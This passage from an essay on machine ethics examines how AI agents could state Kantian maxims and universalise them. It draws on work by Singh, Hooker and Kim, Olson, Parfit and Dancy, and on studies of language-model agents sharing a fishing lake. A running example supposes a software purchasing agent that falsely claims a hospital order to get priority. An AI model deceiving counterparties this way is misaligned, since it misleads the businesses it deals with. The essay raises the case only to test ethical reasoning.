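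Singh's printed definitions happen to block the John Doe maxim because they tie the circumstances to the original agent. When John Doe universalises his maxim, everyone lies whenever John Doe is called John Doe, which means that everyone always lies. But the definitions would also make all 90 buyers lie whenever the original purchasing agent's company ran out of stock, so the empty warehouse, which might be a relevant circumstance, would lose its effect along with the irrelevant name.

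### The most general plan

Tailoring a maxim often misdescribes the agent's reasons, and Hooker and Kim use this to limit tailoring in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*. They treat an action as a conditional plan of the form "if these reasons apply, do this act". A shoplifter's plan might be "if I would like a new watch and can get away with stealing one, I will steal it". The reasons must be jointly sufficient, so that the agent acts whenever they all hold, and individually necessary, so that the agent will not necessarily act if one is missing. The plan must also be maximal, meaning as general as it can be while still describing how the agent reasons.

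In the main example, an ambulance driver with no patient uses the siren to get through traffic. The driver's plan appears to have three conditions: being late for an appointment with the boss, heavy traffic causing the delay, and being able to get away with it. But if the driver would also use the siren when late to collect the children from day care after engine trouble, the boss and the traffic are not the real reasons. The plan is then to use the siren whenever being on time is really important, the siren is the only way to manage it, and nobody will punish the misuse.

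Hooker and Kim write the rule as follows, where C and C′ are sets of conditions and A is the act:

If C ⇒ A is an action plan, and C′ implies C but C does not imply C′, then C′ ⇒ A is not an action plan.

C′ is the narrower set because being late for the boss in heavy traffic implies being late for something important, but not the other way round. Only the general version therefore counts as a plan, which changes the verdict. Few drivers are ever late for the boss in such traffic, so the city would tolerate the narrow version even if all of them acted on it. If every driver in a hurry used the siren, the city would start monitoring them and the driver could no longer expect to get away with it.

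Hooker and Kim regard the human programmer, not the machine, as the agent whose plan is under test. Yet their rule may suit machines better than people, who are poor judges of what they would have done in other situations. A tester can change a fact and run a program's decision again:

1. Record the decision and the facts the agent had.
2. Change one fact and leave the others alone.
3. Run the decision again.
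4. If the agent still acts in the same way, remove that fact from the maxim. If it does not, keep the fact.

Suppose the purchasing agent says it lied because its company was out of stock. The tester changes the order number from 4407 to 4403, and the agent still lies, so the tester drops the order number from the maxim. The tester then restocks the warehouse. If the agent still lies, the shortage was only an excuse, and without it the maxim covers all 90 buyers and fails. If the tester removes the supplier's priority for hospital orders, the agent stops lying, so that priority stays in the maxim.

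An agent can use the same method to choose between "when I am a man" and "when I love a man" in Singh's marriage example. Singh thinks finding the right version takes social knowledge, namely that people generally marry for love. Changing one fact at a time requires knowing only the man's own reasons. He would not marry his partner if he did not love him, but he would still want to marry him if he himself were a woman.

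Changing one fact at a time can give the wrong answer when either of two reasons is enough for the action. Suppose the purchasing agent lies if it is out of stock or if an important customer is waiting, and today both are true. Changing either fact alone does not stop the lie, so the tester would drop both from the maxim and conclude that the agent lies whenever it wants priority. To avoid this mistake, the tester has to change facts in combination. Even then, somebody has to supply the concept that groups the results. Reruns might show that the driver uses the siren for the boss and the day care but not for a film, but they don't supply "really important to be on time" as the idea that covers the first two.

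A stranger problem is that a thief with scruples is more likely to pass the test than a thief without them. Hooker and Kim mention that the shoplifter might steal only if nobody at the shop is likely to lose their job over it. That condition then belongs to the plan and makes it rarer, because few thieves are so careful, but the shop would lose the watch either way.

Maximality also assumes that the agent's real reasons make sense. Hardly any human would lie only when an order number ended in 7, but a programmer could make software do so with one line of code. Rerunning the decision would confirm that the number was a genuine condition, and the maxim would pass.

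The most serious gap appears in Singh's example of a drone that bombs a weapons factory next to a hospital. If a tester removes the hospital from the drone's data and the drone still bombs the factory, the hospital drops out of the maxim, because maximality identifies the agent's reasons *for* acting and the hospital is a reason against. An indifferent drone's maxim would therefore omit the people it was about to hurt, while the maxim of a careful drone, which attacked only when the hospital was empty, would include the hospital.

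### Maxims as underlying principles

Onora O'Neill's later essay *Consistency in Action* (1985) offers another way to exclude details. It treats a maxim as an underlying principle that guides an agent's more specific intentions. A host may offer coffee to one visitor and a tour of the building to another. The host's maxim in both cases is to make the visitor welcome, and the coffee and the tour are details.

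Software that plans in layers has a similar structure, with a general policy at the top and particular steps below it. Testing only the policy would exclude the order number, but it might also exclude the lie, because the purchasing agent's policy could be "get the goods early", which everyone can adopt without contradiction. Testing the steps as well would include the lie, but also all the details that someone could use to make a tailored maxim.

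Patricia Kitcher's *What Is a Maxim?* (2003) adds a motive, such as self-interest or duty, to the triple of circumstances, act and purpose. Kitcher adds it to capture Kant's idea that acts have moral worth when people do them from duty, and she accepts that the triple is enough for the universalisation test. Still, including the motive makes it more awkward to tailor a maxim with irrelevant circumstances. A liar who acts from self-interest would have to explain how being called John Doe is relevant to that motive.

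A programmer could use the agent's world model to check each circumstance, keeping it in the maxim only if it affected how well the act served the purpose or how much the purpose was worth to the agent. An empty warehouse makes an early delivery more valuable, so it would stay. The last digit of the order number affects neither, so it would be removed, even if somebody had programmed the agent to depend on it. The maxim would then describe reasons that could make sense of the lie, but it would not accurately describe how this particular agent decides. The check also fails to include the hospital, because patients next door do not make the bombing any less effective.

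### Rules of moral salience

Barbara Herman argues that people need to see what matters morally in a situation before they can form a maxim. They do this with what she calls rules of moral salience. Sanwoolu (2025) identifies four features of these rules in *Kantian deontology for AI*. They pick out what deserves moral attention without judging it, and they shape how people perceive a situation. People learn them through moral education, and Herman grounds them in the moral law.

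A drone with such rules might have learned to include in its maxim any civilians its weapons could injure. Its maxim would then be Singh's fuller one, which includes the hospital. Yet this may not change the result of the practical contradiction test. If every army at war bombed factories beside hospitals, the bombing might still shorten wars. The patients would matter only at the later stage of Kant's procedure, where an agent asks whether it could rationally will such a world, given that it might need a hospital itself. A drone never needs a hospital, so its programmer would have to specify whose needs count.

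Because people learn the rules from their community, they can learn bad ones. *Practical judgment as reflective judgment* (Vaccarino Bremner, 2022) notes that Herman's rules are contingent and depend on culture and education. An agent trained on the records of a purchasing department where everyone exaggerated might never learn that a false claim is worth mentioning in its maxim.

Vaccarino Bremner also doubts that the rules have the Kantian basis Herman gives them. Herman appeals to a passage in which Kant describes our awareness of the moral law as a "fact of reason". But in that passage Kant moves straight on to the Formula of Universal Law and calls that formula the fundamental law of practical reason. If the moral law is just that formula, an agent cannot learn from it what to notice before applying it. Somebody would then have to add the rules to Kant's test.

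O'Neill rejects this whole approach because she thinks that people who worry about salience assess a situation as spectators, whereas an agent has to decide on an act that does not exist yet. Someone who notices bullying still has to decide whether to step in. This division would appeal to an engineer, who could build one component to describe the situation and another to choose the act. Vaccarino Bremner replies that the description already largely determines the choice. The obvious response is to intervene if the first component outputs "bullying", but to laugh it off if it outputs "teasing".

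### Judgement that revises the maxim

Kant held that applying rules takes a separate ability, the power of judgement. Dunn (2023), in *Reflections of Reason*, explains why no further rule can replace it. A doctor may know exactly what typhoid is and still fail to diagnose it in a patient. A rule for when to apply the concept "typhoid" would not solve the problem, because the doctor would need another rule for applying that one, and so on without end. Kant concluded that people can practise judgement but cannot be taught it.

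A program avoids the endless series of rules in one sense, because its classifier returns "typhoid" or "not typhoid" without looking up a rule for running itself. However, this only guarantees that the program will stop with an answer. To find out whether the answer is right, somebody has to compare it with real cases, which takes the ability the classifier was meant to replace.

Kant distinguished two uses of judgement. In determining judgement, a person has a general concept or rule and applies it to a particular case. In reflecting judgement, the person has only the case and has to find the rule. Dunn argues that moral decisions are determining judgements in which reflection also plays a large part. Vaccarino Bremner goes further and argues that agents form maxims through reflection. On this account, an agent starts with a general maxim, meets a case that fits it badly, and revises the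 maxim to include the new feature. The maxims an agent already holds also help it to see which features matter.

Sanwoolu compares the two accounts using the example of an agent who promised under duress to give Toby $5,000. On Dunn's account, as Sanwoolu reads it, the agent compares the case with the maxim of keeping promises and finds that a forced promise is not valid. The maxim therefore does not apply, but it is unclear which maxim the agent should use instead. On Vaccarino Bremner's account, the agent revises the maxim to cover promises made under duress, then tests the new version. Sanwoolu prefers this account because it explains where the new maxim comes from. Sanwoolu also suggests that transformers, the networks behind language models, could stand in for human judgement.

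Both accounts start after someone has noticed that the duress matters. The method of revision would not prevent an agent from writing a maxim about an irrelevant circumstance, such as having made the promise on a Tuesday. Sanwoolu's revised maxim, that breaking promises made under duress is *acceptable*, also already contains the verdict that the test is supposed to produce.

A neutral version might be "when someone has forced me to promise money, I will break the promise to keep the money". Sanwoolu thinks the revised maxim will surely pass, but this version might not. If everyone broke forced promises, robbers would stop accepting them and take the money at once. Breaking such a promise would then no longer be a way to keep the money, which is much the same contradiction Kantians find in the false promise. So the test may give an implausible answer even after an agent has chosen a plausible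 circumstance.

### Leaving circumstances out

Olson avoids the choice by writing maxims without circumstances, at least until further work shows how to include context safely. The proof about the false promise would keep tailoring out of FULL even if maxims included circumstances, because it assumes that a single false promise destroys all trust. Karli's lie alone would therefore produce the contradiction, even if her maxim applied only to her.

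Olson plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most", so that promising could survive an occasional lie. This would make the background facts more realistic, but it would also help a liar whose maxim applies only in rare circumstances. FULL has no separate place for circumstances, so the liar could include them in the description of the act. Olson's universalisation procedure replaces the names of individuals with variables, so it would remove John Doe's name from a maxim. It would not remove a property such as "has an order number ending in 7" from the definition of an act type.

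Omitting circumstances also makes some good acts look bad. The maxim "use the siren to arrive quickly" fits both a paramedic with a dying patient and Hooker and Kim's driver who is late for the boss. If everyone who wanted to arrive quickly used a siren, other drivers would stop making way, so the maxim would fail for the paramedic too. Rewriting the purpose as "to save a patient" would fix this, but only by moving the medical emergency from the circumstances into the purpose.

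Korsgaard's defence of lying to the murderer at the door depends on the murderer hiding his plans, a fact that has no obvious place in a maxim made up only of an act and a purpose. The maxim "Say something false to protect a friend" omits this fact, so it also covers lies to teachers, employers and the police, who would soon learn not to believe what people say on a friend's behalf.

### The particularist objection

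Moral particularists doubt that any fixed set of principles could make these choices. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, gives a sequence of three judgements, which Vaccarino Bremner and Sanwoolu both discuss:

1. If you are causing someone pain, you are doing something wrong.
2. If the pain is a legal punishment for a recognised offence, you are not doing something wrong.
3. If the court convicted the person unjustly, you are doing something wrong after all.

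An agent that tested a maxim about causing pain would get one verdict, and an agent that also included the fact that the pain was a punishment would get the opposite one. Either agent could always have missed a further fact that would reverse the verdict again. Dancy objects that Kant's principle does not act "as a test of whether a consideration is morally relevant". It can be applied only after someone has decided which facts are relevant.

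Default rules can represent all three judgements, so the reversals alone are no obstacle to a program. The difficulty is listing the exceptions, which Dancy thinks are endless. He bases this on holism about reasons, the view that a feature can count for an act in one case and against it, or not at all, in another. Barrish (2018), in *The Shape of Ethics*, gives the example of happiness, which normally counts in favour of an act, but a torturer's enjoyment makes torture worse.

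Holism also implies that a programmer cannot safely delete the day of the week from every maxim. Barrish points out that acting on a Tuesday is normally irrelevant, but becomes relevant if the person had promised to act on a Tuesday. Other facts matter indirectly, either by determining whether something counts as a reason at all or by making a reason stronger or weaker, as when the promise was to a friend. A rule that selected only reasons for or against the act would leave these indirect facts out.

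Thomas Hill, a Kant scholar, asks particularists what good reasons have in common, and they tend to answer that good reasons have nothing in common. Barrish tries to combine the two views, using Kant's theory to explain why reasons count and particularism to describe how they behave in actual cases. He defines a good reason as one that "appears in a properly formulated maxim", but he also holds that formulating a maxim properly takes careful attention to reasons. Unless Kant's principle can identify the reasons by itself, which Dancy denies, a program would need the maxim to find the reasons and the reasons to formulate the maxim, so it could not begin.

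The same difficulty has a history in AI, beginning with the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The original problem was how a logic could represent what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unaffected fact. The event calculus, in which facts persist by default, is one solution. Philosophers then used the name for the wider problem of how a reasoner finds the relevant parts of its knowledge without examining all of it. If the purchasing agent stores 40 facts about an order, it can choose from about 1.1 trillion sets of circumstances. Testing them all would be impractical. Even if it could, some would pass, others would fail, and the agent would still have to decide which set belonged in its maxim.

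In *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009), Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argue that the wider frame problem supports two claims about ethics. The first is that exceptionless general principles cannot fully capture morality, and the second is that people can master morality without such principles. However, facts about how minds work may not support the first claim. Morality could have exceptionless principles that nobody consults, just as exact laws govern the motion of a ball that people catch without solving equations. The second claim is more useful to a programmer because it implies that an agent might learn to pick out relevant facts without anyone writing a complete list, although nobody could then check its choices against one.

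### Rare acts and mixed maxims

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit raises the rarity objection, which is that a wrongdoer can pass Kant's universal law test if few people could ever do the same thing. Parfit imagines a thief whose maxim is to steal a wallet from a woman in white who is eating strawberries and reading the last page of Spinoza's *Ethics*. The thief could will that everyone act on this maxim, since almost nobody will get the chance.

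Hooker and Kim have a good answer to this thief. He would presumably have robbed a woman reading a different book, so the book does not belong in his maxim. But they have no answer to a plan that is both sincere and rare. If the purchasing agent really lies only when its warehouse is empty, its maxim cannot truthfully be made more general, and 10 of 15 claims are still true.

One possible repair is to ask whether the act would still work if its circumstances were common. If all 90 buyers ran out of stock on the same day, they would all lie, and the maxim would fail. An agent with a world model could run this check easily. But calling an ambulance during a heart attack would also fail this check, since no city has enough ambulances for everyone at once. The check can't be used to distinguish the caller from the liar, because both depend on others not needing the same thing.

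Some harmless maxims fail the ordinary test for a similar reason. Richard McCarty's *False Negatives of the Categorical Imperative* (2015) gives the example "I'll withdraw all my savings on April 15th". If everyone did this, the banks would run out of money. McCarty argues that adding an appropriate conditional clause can make such a maxim pass without letting wrong acts pass in other cases. The clause might be "provided the bank can pay everyone who asks".

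A program would need to know which clauses are appropriate, because a similar clause seems to excuse the hospital lie. Suppose the purchasing agent's maxim is to lie only if fewer than 10 other buyers are lying that day, and that buyers can see how many have lied. If everyone acts on this maxim, the lying stops at 10. The supplier then receives 20 claims, half of them true, and honours them all. This clause limits an act to occasions when there is room for it, as the earlier one does, but only this one excuses a deception.

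Parfit's mixed maxims objection concerns principles that are too general. Someone whose maxim is "never lie" may be unable to will it as a universal law, because people sometimes need to lie to murderers. Kant's formula would then imply that this person acts wrongly when they truthfully tell a stranger the time. Likewise, an egoist whose only maxim is "do whatever is best for me" would act wrongly when they save a drowning child in the hope of a reward.

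A software agent that maximises expected utility resembles the egoist, because the most general description of everything it does is "choose whatever has the highest expected utility". If that were its maxim, its lies and its honest orders would all get the same verdict. Hooker and Kim's rule avoids this by broadening the conditions while holding the act fixed. The agent then has one maxim of lying when lying has the highest expected utility and another of ordering honestly when honesty does, so the test can prohibit the lie without prohibiting the honest order.

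An agent that holds the act fixed must already have the right description of it. Parfit's own remedy has the same requirement. He drops the person's general policy from the test and considers what the person is doing, described in a morally relevant way, so whoever describes the act must still decide what is relevant.

### Finding relevant facts without moral knowledge

An agent can exclude an order number from its maxim without any moral knowledge, either by rerunning its decision or by checking in its world model whether the number is relevant to its purpose. Including the hospital in the drone's maxim is harder, because neither method gives a drone that is indifferent to the patients any reason to mention them.

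The smallest remedy might be to instruct the agent to include in the maxim every person whom the act is likely to harm. Lindner and Bentzen's models already have an entry for who suffers from what, so a program could follow this instruction once somebody had filled in that entry. The instruction contains moral knowledge of the kind found in Herman's rules, because it specifies which of the act's many effects belong in the maxim, even though it does not state that harming people is wrong.

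In Dancy's example, this instruction would include the pain in the maxim, but not the punishment or the unjust conviction, because the prisoner may suffer just as much whether or not the sentence is lawful or the verdict is right. To include those facts, the agent would have to know that a court can sometimes justify causing pain, and that convicting an innocent person removes the justification.

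## Turning one agent's maxim into a universal law

A maxim with a settled act, purpose and circumstances still describes particular individuals. Karli's maxim mentions Karli and Jan, and the purchasing agent's mentions one buyer and one supplier. To model everyone acting on such a maxim, a program has to decide whether each individual becomes "all" or "some". It then has to work out what would happen in the resulting world.

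### Replacing names with variables

A universal law can't require everyone to do exactly what Karli did, to the same friend at the same time and place. Olson wants the law to describe acts and purposes of the relevant *type*, and notes that O'Neill and Herman have pointed out how hard it is to automate this. FULL uses a mechanical substitution of symbols:

1. List the agent and every individual named in the purpose.
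2. List every other individual named in the act.
3. Replace each name with its own variable wherever the name occurs. The variable keeps the name's sort, such as agent or object.
4. Attach "for all" to the variables from the first list.
5. Attach "there is some" to the variables from the second list, and write the law as "if the agent wills the purpose, the agent does the act".

Karli's purpose mentions only Karli, so she becomes "all". Jan appears only in the act and becomes "some":

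∀a₁ [Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → ∃a₂ Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂))]

One such universal law is that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone. The procedure replaces only names, so any quantifier a human has already put in the maxim stays. For example, Karli's maxim of never helping anyone, for the sake of leisure, becomes the law that nobody who wants leisure helps anyone.

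In the maxim "the buyer falsely tells the supplier that its order is for a hospital, so that the buyer gets priority", the buyer becomes "all" and the supplier becomes "some". The resulting law is that everyone who wants priority makes a false hospital claim to some agent. The buyers could satisfy this law by lying to someone other than the supplier, and the supplier would notice nothing. The example has only one supplier, but the program can't take this into account unless a human adds it as a background fact.

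The law also covers the 10 buyers who really are ordering for hospitals, because they want priority too and FULL has no circumstances that exclude them. They can't falsely claim that their orders are for hospitals, so the lie fails the test, but for the wrong reason. An honest hospital's maxim also fails. The maxim is to say truthfully that its order is for a hospital, to get priority. As a law, it would have all 100 buyers truthfully say this, and 90 of them can't. Adding the circumstance "when my order is for a hospital" to this maxim would solve the problem.

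### Moving a name into the purpose

Suppose a human describes Karli's purpose as "travel money from Jan". Jan is now on the first list, so she becomes "all":

∀a₁ ∀a₂ [Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoneyFrom(a₁, a₂)) → Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂))]

Under the revised law, everyone who wants travel money from a particular person makes a false promise to that person. Karli's action is unchanged, but the law now covers different people. It applies to an employee who wants her employer to refund a train fare, and no longer applies to someone who wants travel money but has no lender in mind. A human would also have to rewrite Olson's background facts, which mention having travel money but not who it comes from.

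The same change improves the hospital law. If the purpose is "priority from the supplier", everyone who wants priority from a given supplier lies to that supplier, and the law no longer involves the florist.

The wording of a murder maxim can reverse the verdict. In Olson's version, Karli murders Jan in order to be hired over Jan and hold the job securely. Because Jan is part of the purpose, the universal law is that everyone murders every rival they want to be hired over. Somebody wants to be hired over Karli and therefore murders her, which produces the contradiction. If the purpose is only to hold the job securely, Jan appears only in the act. Everyone who wants to hold the job securely then murders *somebody*, but this doesn't imply that anyone murders Karli. The maxim therefore passes unless a human adds a fact that makes her a victim.

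The counterfactual test for purposes might help an agent choose between the two wordings, but here it favours the one that fails to rule out the murder. If somebody guaranteed Karli the job, she would have no reason to kill Jan, so her purpose is to get the job, and Jan is only an obstacle.

### People, conditions and reasons

In Singh's system, only the act has a blank for the person acting. If the act is "... falsely promises Jan to repay a loan", universalising the maxim makes everyone lie to Jan, and other lenders have no reason to become suspicious. The goal also stays fixed, so the other liars act without any goal of their own.

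Hooker and Kim put a gap in every condition as well. Their generalisation formula applies to a plan of the form "if reasons C apply to agent a, then a does A". The plan is generalisable only if

◇P(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x)))

Here P means "it is physically possible that", ◇ means "the agent can rationally believe that", and ⇒ means that someone thinks the reasons justify the act. The agent must be able to rationally believe that everyone could adopt the plan while the agent's own reasons still applied and the agent still acted on them.

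If everyone stole for the shoplifter's reasons, which are that he wants a new watch and can get away with the theft, the shop would put its watches under glass and install a security system. He could then no longer get away with it, so that reason would no longer apply and the plan would fail. The formula has no separate place for a purpose, so his wish for a watch is also a condition, and it still holds when the maxim is universalised.

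The formula replaces only the agent, so if the plan mentioned Jan, its universal version would have everyone lying to Jan. Hooker and Kim can avoid this with their rule that a plan must be as general as the agent's real reasons. If Karli would have lied to any lender, the plan must not mention Jan.

They derive the formula from the universality of reason, the idea that reasons which justify an act for one person justify it for anyone to whom they apply. Forschler, in *From Supervenience to "Universal Law"*, distinguishes this idea from Kant's formula and argues that Kant replaced the idea with the formula. The difference matters for the hospital lie because a buyer could admit that any of the other 89 would be equally justified in being the day's only liar, without accepting a world in which all 90 lie at once.

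### Test propositions

An agent cannot predict from the formula or the substitution procedure that shops will lock up their watches. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, propose settling such questions by observation. They fill in the generalisation formula for a particular plan to get a "test proposition", and the plan is ethical only if this proposition is true.

For the shoplifter, the proposition is that he can rationally believe he would still get away with the theft if everyone stole for his reasons. Kim and colleagues suggest testing this by asking shop owners how they would react to widespread theft. For a plan to use an ambulance's siren whenever it saves time, the evidence is whether other drivers would start to ignore sirens if all ambulances used them on every trip. The researchers think a program could generate such propositions fairly easily and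 use machine learning to judge whether they are true. The ethical principle comes from the formula, so the program doesn't have to infer what people *ought* to do from what they do.

However, nobody can observe the universalised world. The supplier's records might cover a thousand days, and each day it might have received 10 true hospital claims and at most one lie, and honoured them all. A model trained on these records would probably predict that the supplier honours hospital claims however many it receives. The supplier's threshold of one half would appear in the data only if false claims had outnumbered true ones on some past day. Somebody could ask the supplier how it would react, as Kim and colleagues would ask the shop owners, but people don't always know how they would react to something that has never happened.

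The words "physically possible" also make the test too easy to pass. It is physically possible, though unlikely, that every shop would go on leaving its watches unguarded. Kim and colleagues accept this kind of possibility in one of their driving examples, where a driver brakes hard to avoid a pedestrian while another car follows closely. They conclude that braking does not violate the following driver's autonomy, because the braking driver can rationally believe that the cars may not collide, "even if this is improbable". By that standard, the theft would pass too. To condemn it, they need a test of what would *probably* happen.

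### What one false promise does under B3

Under FULL's fact B3, people believe promises to repay only if nobody makes a false one. This produces the right verdict on Karli's lie, but it also implies that honest borrowers act wrongly.

Suppose Karli fully intends to repay Jan. Her maxim is to make an honest promise in order to have travel money. The background facts now include one more truth, which is that a stranger called Tom makes a false promise to somebody else. Under Olson's rules, the test then runs as follows:

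1. Tom makes a false promise, so by B3 nobody believes promises to repay.
2. By B2, a promise that nobody believes does not bring anyone travel money. An honest promise is a kind of promise, so Karli's will not bring her any.
3. The universalised world differs from Karli's own only in containing the universal law, so Tom's lie and its effects are part of it. By R3, Karli wills that her promise does not cause her to have travel money.
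4. By R6, acting on her maxim implies that her promise *does* cause this, so by R3 she wills that as well.
5. R2 rules out willing both, so her honest promise is impermissible.

This argument does not use the universal law. Because Tom lied, Karli is not permitted to borrow money honestly. To avoid this result, whoever supplies the background facts would have to leave out every false promise.

The supplier tolerates far more lies. After one lie, 10 of 11 claims are true, and the supplier keeps honouring claims until the eleventh lie, when only 10 of 21 are true.

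Singh's "convention of trust" errs in the other direction, since it removes belief in a statement only if everyone utters it falsely. In the universalised hospital case, 90 buyers lie but 10 tell the truth, so the convention never applies. This table treats "my order is for a hospital" as the same statement whoever makes it:

| Assumption about belief | Lies needed to end belief, with 100 buyers | Does one lie make honest claims useless? | Do 90 lies make lying useless? |
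|---|---|---|---|
| Olson's B3, applied to hospital claims | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| The supplier's threshold of one half | 11 | No | Yes |
| Singh's convention of trust | 100 | No | No |

Only the threshold separates the honest buyer from the liar.

### "Most" and "few"

"Some promises are false" is true whether there is one liar or a million, while "all promises are false" is untrue as long as a single person is honest. Trust breaks down somewhere in between, an observation Olson credits to Powers. Olson wants to add generalised quantifiers, which compare the sizes of groups. For example, "most claims are true" means that more claims are true than false.

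If there are exactly 100 claims, a programmer could express "most claims are true" by writing that there are 51 different claims and that each of them is true. But this formula would be wrong for 200 claims, and no single formula of first-order logic expresses "most" for groups of every size. "Few" poses a further difficulty because it has no fixed limit. One false statement in ten might be few for a supplier but far too many for a blood bank.

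Suppose Olson replaced B3 with "people believe promises to repay only if most such promises are honest". Tom's lie would then do no harm, and Karli could borrow honestly. But condemning her *false* promise would require more than B1, which covers only one other person who wants travel money. If 1,000 people promise to repay a loan this year and 50 of them want the money for travel, 950 promises are still honest when all 50 lie. Lenders still believe promises, so Karli's lie passes. If her purpose were "money", all 1,000 would lie and her lie would fail. With a realistic quantifier, the program has to estimate how many people share the agent's purpose, which depends on how broadly somebody has worded that purpose.

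Another approach is the commonsense reasoning that Powers considers, in which a default rule might be to believe a promise unless there is evidence against it. Evidence against Tom would then override the rule for his promise but not for Karli's. However, a programmer would still have to specify how many exceptions it would take for people to abandon the rule, because the rule itself does not include a number.

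### How people judge "what if everyone did that?"

*The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) studied threshold problems, in which an act is harmless if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do. It found that some people take account of how many others share the agent's purpose.

In the main story, 20 holidaymakers fish in a lake and a more powerful hook becomes available. Nothing happens if fewer than three people use it, but the fish die out if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. The story has two versions, and John's act has the same actual effects in both. In one, the other 19 have no interest in the hook, and 76% of participants thought John's act acceptable. In the other, all 19 would like to use it but have decided not to, and only 44% did.

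In a second experiment, everyone in the scenario was interested in using the hook, and the danger to the fish varied. When the hook would endanger the fish only if too many people used it, 51% of participants accepted John's act, compared with 93% when any number of people could use it safely.

Levine and colleagues think people ask what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do the act. In their model, the probability that someone finds an act acceptable is

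1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

where n is the number of people who would act if they felt free to, U(0) is everyone's total welfare if nobody acts, and U(n) is their welfare if all n do. The number τ sets how strongly the difference in welfare affects the judgement, and β sets a general leaning towards accepting or rejecting.

Counting only interested people avoids the familiar absurdity that becoming a dentist is wrong because society would collapse if everyone did it. Few people want to be dentists, so everyone can be free to become one. FULL handles this case less well because it would turn "become a dentist to earn a living" into a law under which everyone who wants to earn a living becomes a dentist. The maxim would then fail because there would be far too few patients for all the dentists.

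The same researchers also tested whether people look for a practical contradiction. They changed the story so that John runs a tour boat and a new motor oil would raise his profits. The oil would also raise the fishermen's profits, but if too many people used it, it would kill the fish, which John does not need. About 71% accepted his using it when nobody else was interested, and 42% when everyone was. But 90% of a separate group thought that John would be no less likely to achieve his goal if everyone used the oil. Participants therefore seem to have been thinking about the fishermen's losses, not about whether John's plan would defeat itself. A program that applied the practical reading of Kant would permit John to use the oil where many people would not, though this doesn't refute that reading, which concerns how people should reason.

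Even in threshold problems, most participants did not universalise. When Levine and colleagues asked each participant about different numbers of interested people, 55% always accepted John's act and 18% never did. The other 27% changed their answers, mostly around the threshold. In the first hook experiment, the researchers excluded nearly 400 of 1,000 recruits because they failed control questions, including one about whether they accepted that nobody else would act.

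Children aged 4 to 11 showed the effect more weakly in a story about taking stones from a path. Of those who heard both versions of the story, 143 gave the same answer to each, 26 switched in the direction the model predicts and 11 switched the other way. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* groups this kind of thinking with imagined bargaining, since both involve working out what everyone could agree to.

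In all these experiments, the researchers decided which rule to universalise, so the experiments don't show how people know that John's rule is "everybody may use the hook" rather than "everybody named John may use the hook".

### Language models sharing a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied a similar question with language models in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In their simulation, GovSim, five agents running on the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and then discuss the results, and the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. The agents can therefore take 10 tons each per month indefinitely, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends for good. Two other scenarios, about a pasture and a polluted river, use the same mathematics. The best of 15 models, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in only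 53% of runs.

Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence to each agent's memory, saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Groups survived four months longer on average. They attribute this to universalisation, but the simulation had already calculated the sustainable amount and put it in the sentence, so the agents did not have to universalise anything. The comparison agents received no such sentence, so the improvement could have come from the "if everyone" reasoning or from knowing the limit.

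A replication gives some reason to suspect the latter. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, ran the fishing scenario three times for each model, with and without the sentence:

| Model | Months survived without the sentence | Months survived with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 |
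| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 |

GPT-4o agents survived with or without the sentence, but it raised each agent's average catch from 71 tons to 116, out of a possible 120. Knowing the exact limit gives a cautious agent a reason to take more, which a warning about everyone taking too much does not.

How the researchers described the situation also mattered. Curvo and colleagues wrote a version with the same mathematics in which housemates have to remove rubbish instead of sharing fish. Llama-3-8B, which ran out of fish in two months in the lake version, kept the house habitable for all 12 months without any extra sentence.

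These models are now old. Better reasoning should make a limit easier to calculate, but it may not make agents respect it. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation.

Another approach is to train a model to value universalisable choices. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) describes an economic model by Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull in which an agent has a degree of morality k between 0 and 1. The agent puts weight 1 − k on the payoff it would get given what others actually do, and weight k on the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does. At k = 0 it is purely self-interested, and at k = 1 it makes the universalisable choice.

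In the earlier example, the hospital lie was worth 29 to the purchasing agent if it worked and 19 if it did not, while an honest order was worth 20. If nobody else lies, the lie is worth 29(1 − k) + 19k, or 29 − 10k, so the agent lies if k is below 0.9. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports on a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to follow Kantian preferences in economic games. The model cooperated at high rates when universal cooperation gave the best result for everyone, though its actions did not always fit its stated beliefs. In such games the researchers supply the payoffs, so the model does not have to predict what would happen if everyone acted alike.

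Universalising a maxim is unusually simple in GovSim because all five agents have the same role and the same right to fish. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) studies groups in which one agent may take everything that is left. In those groups, "What if everyone did that?" has no clear meaning because only one agent can do it.

A rule that everyone follows may need to assign different actions to different agents, even when the agents are equals. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had copies of a language model pick up coloured balls without communicating. When a ball could go to only one agent, two copies that reasoned alike chose the same ball, collided, revised their choices in the same way and collided again. With no randomness in their choices, they never finished the task, even when one was labelled "Leader" and the other "Follower". The maxim "Take the most obvious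 ball" thus defeated itself when everyone actually acted on it.

Yuan and colleagues solved the problem by having each agent work out a division of labour for the whole team and then do the share assigned to its role. Across all their versions of the task, these agents had a success rate of 99.6%, compared with 71.1% for agents that tried to predict each other's choices.

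## Using language models to write maxims and translate them into logic

A program needs a written maxim before it can universalise it. A language model is the obvious candidate to write one, since it can read a log or a story and write both English and logic. It could be the input parser that Singh imagined in 2022.

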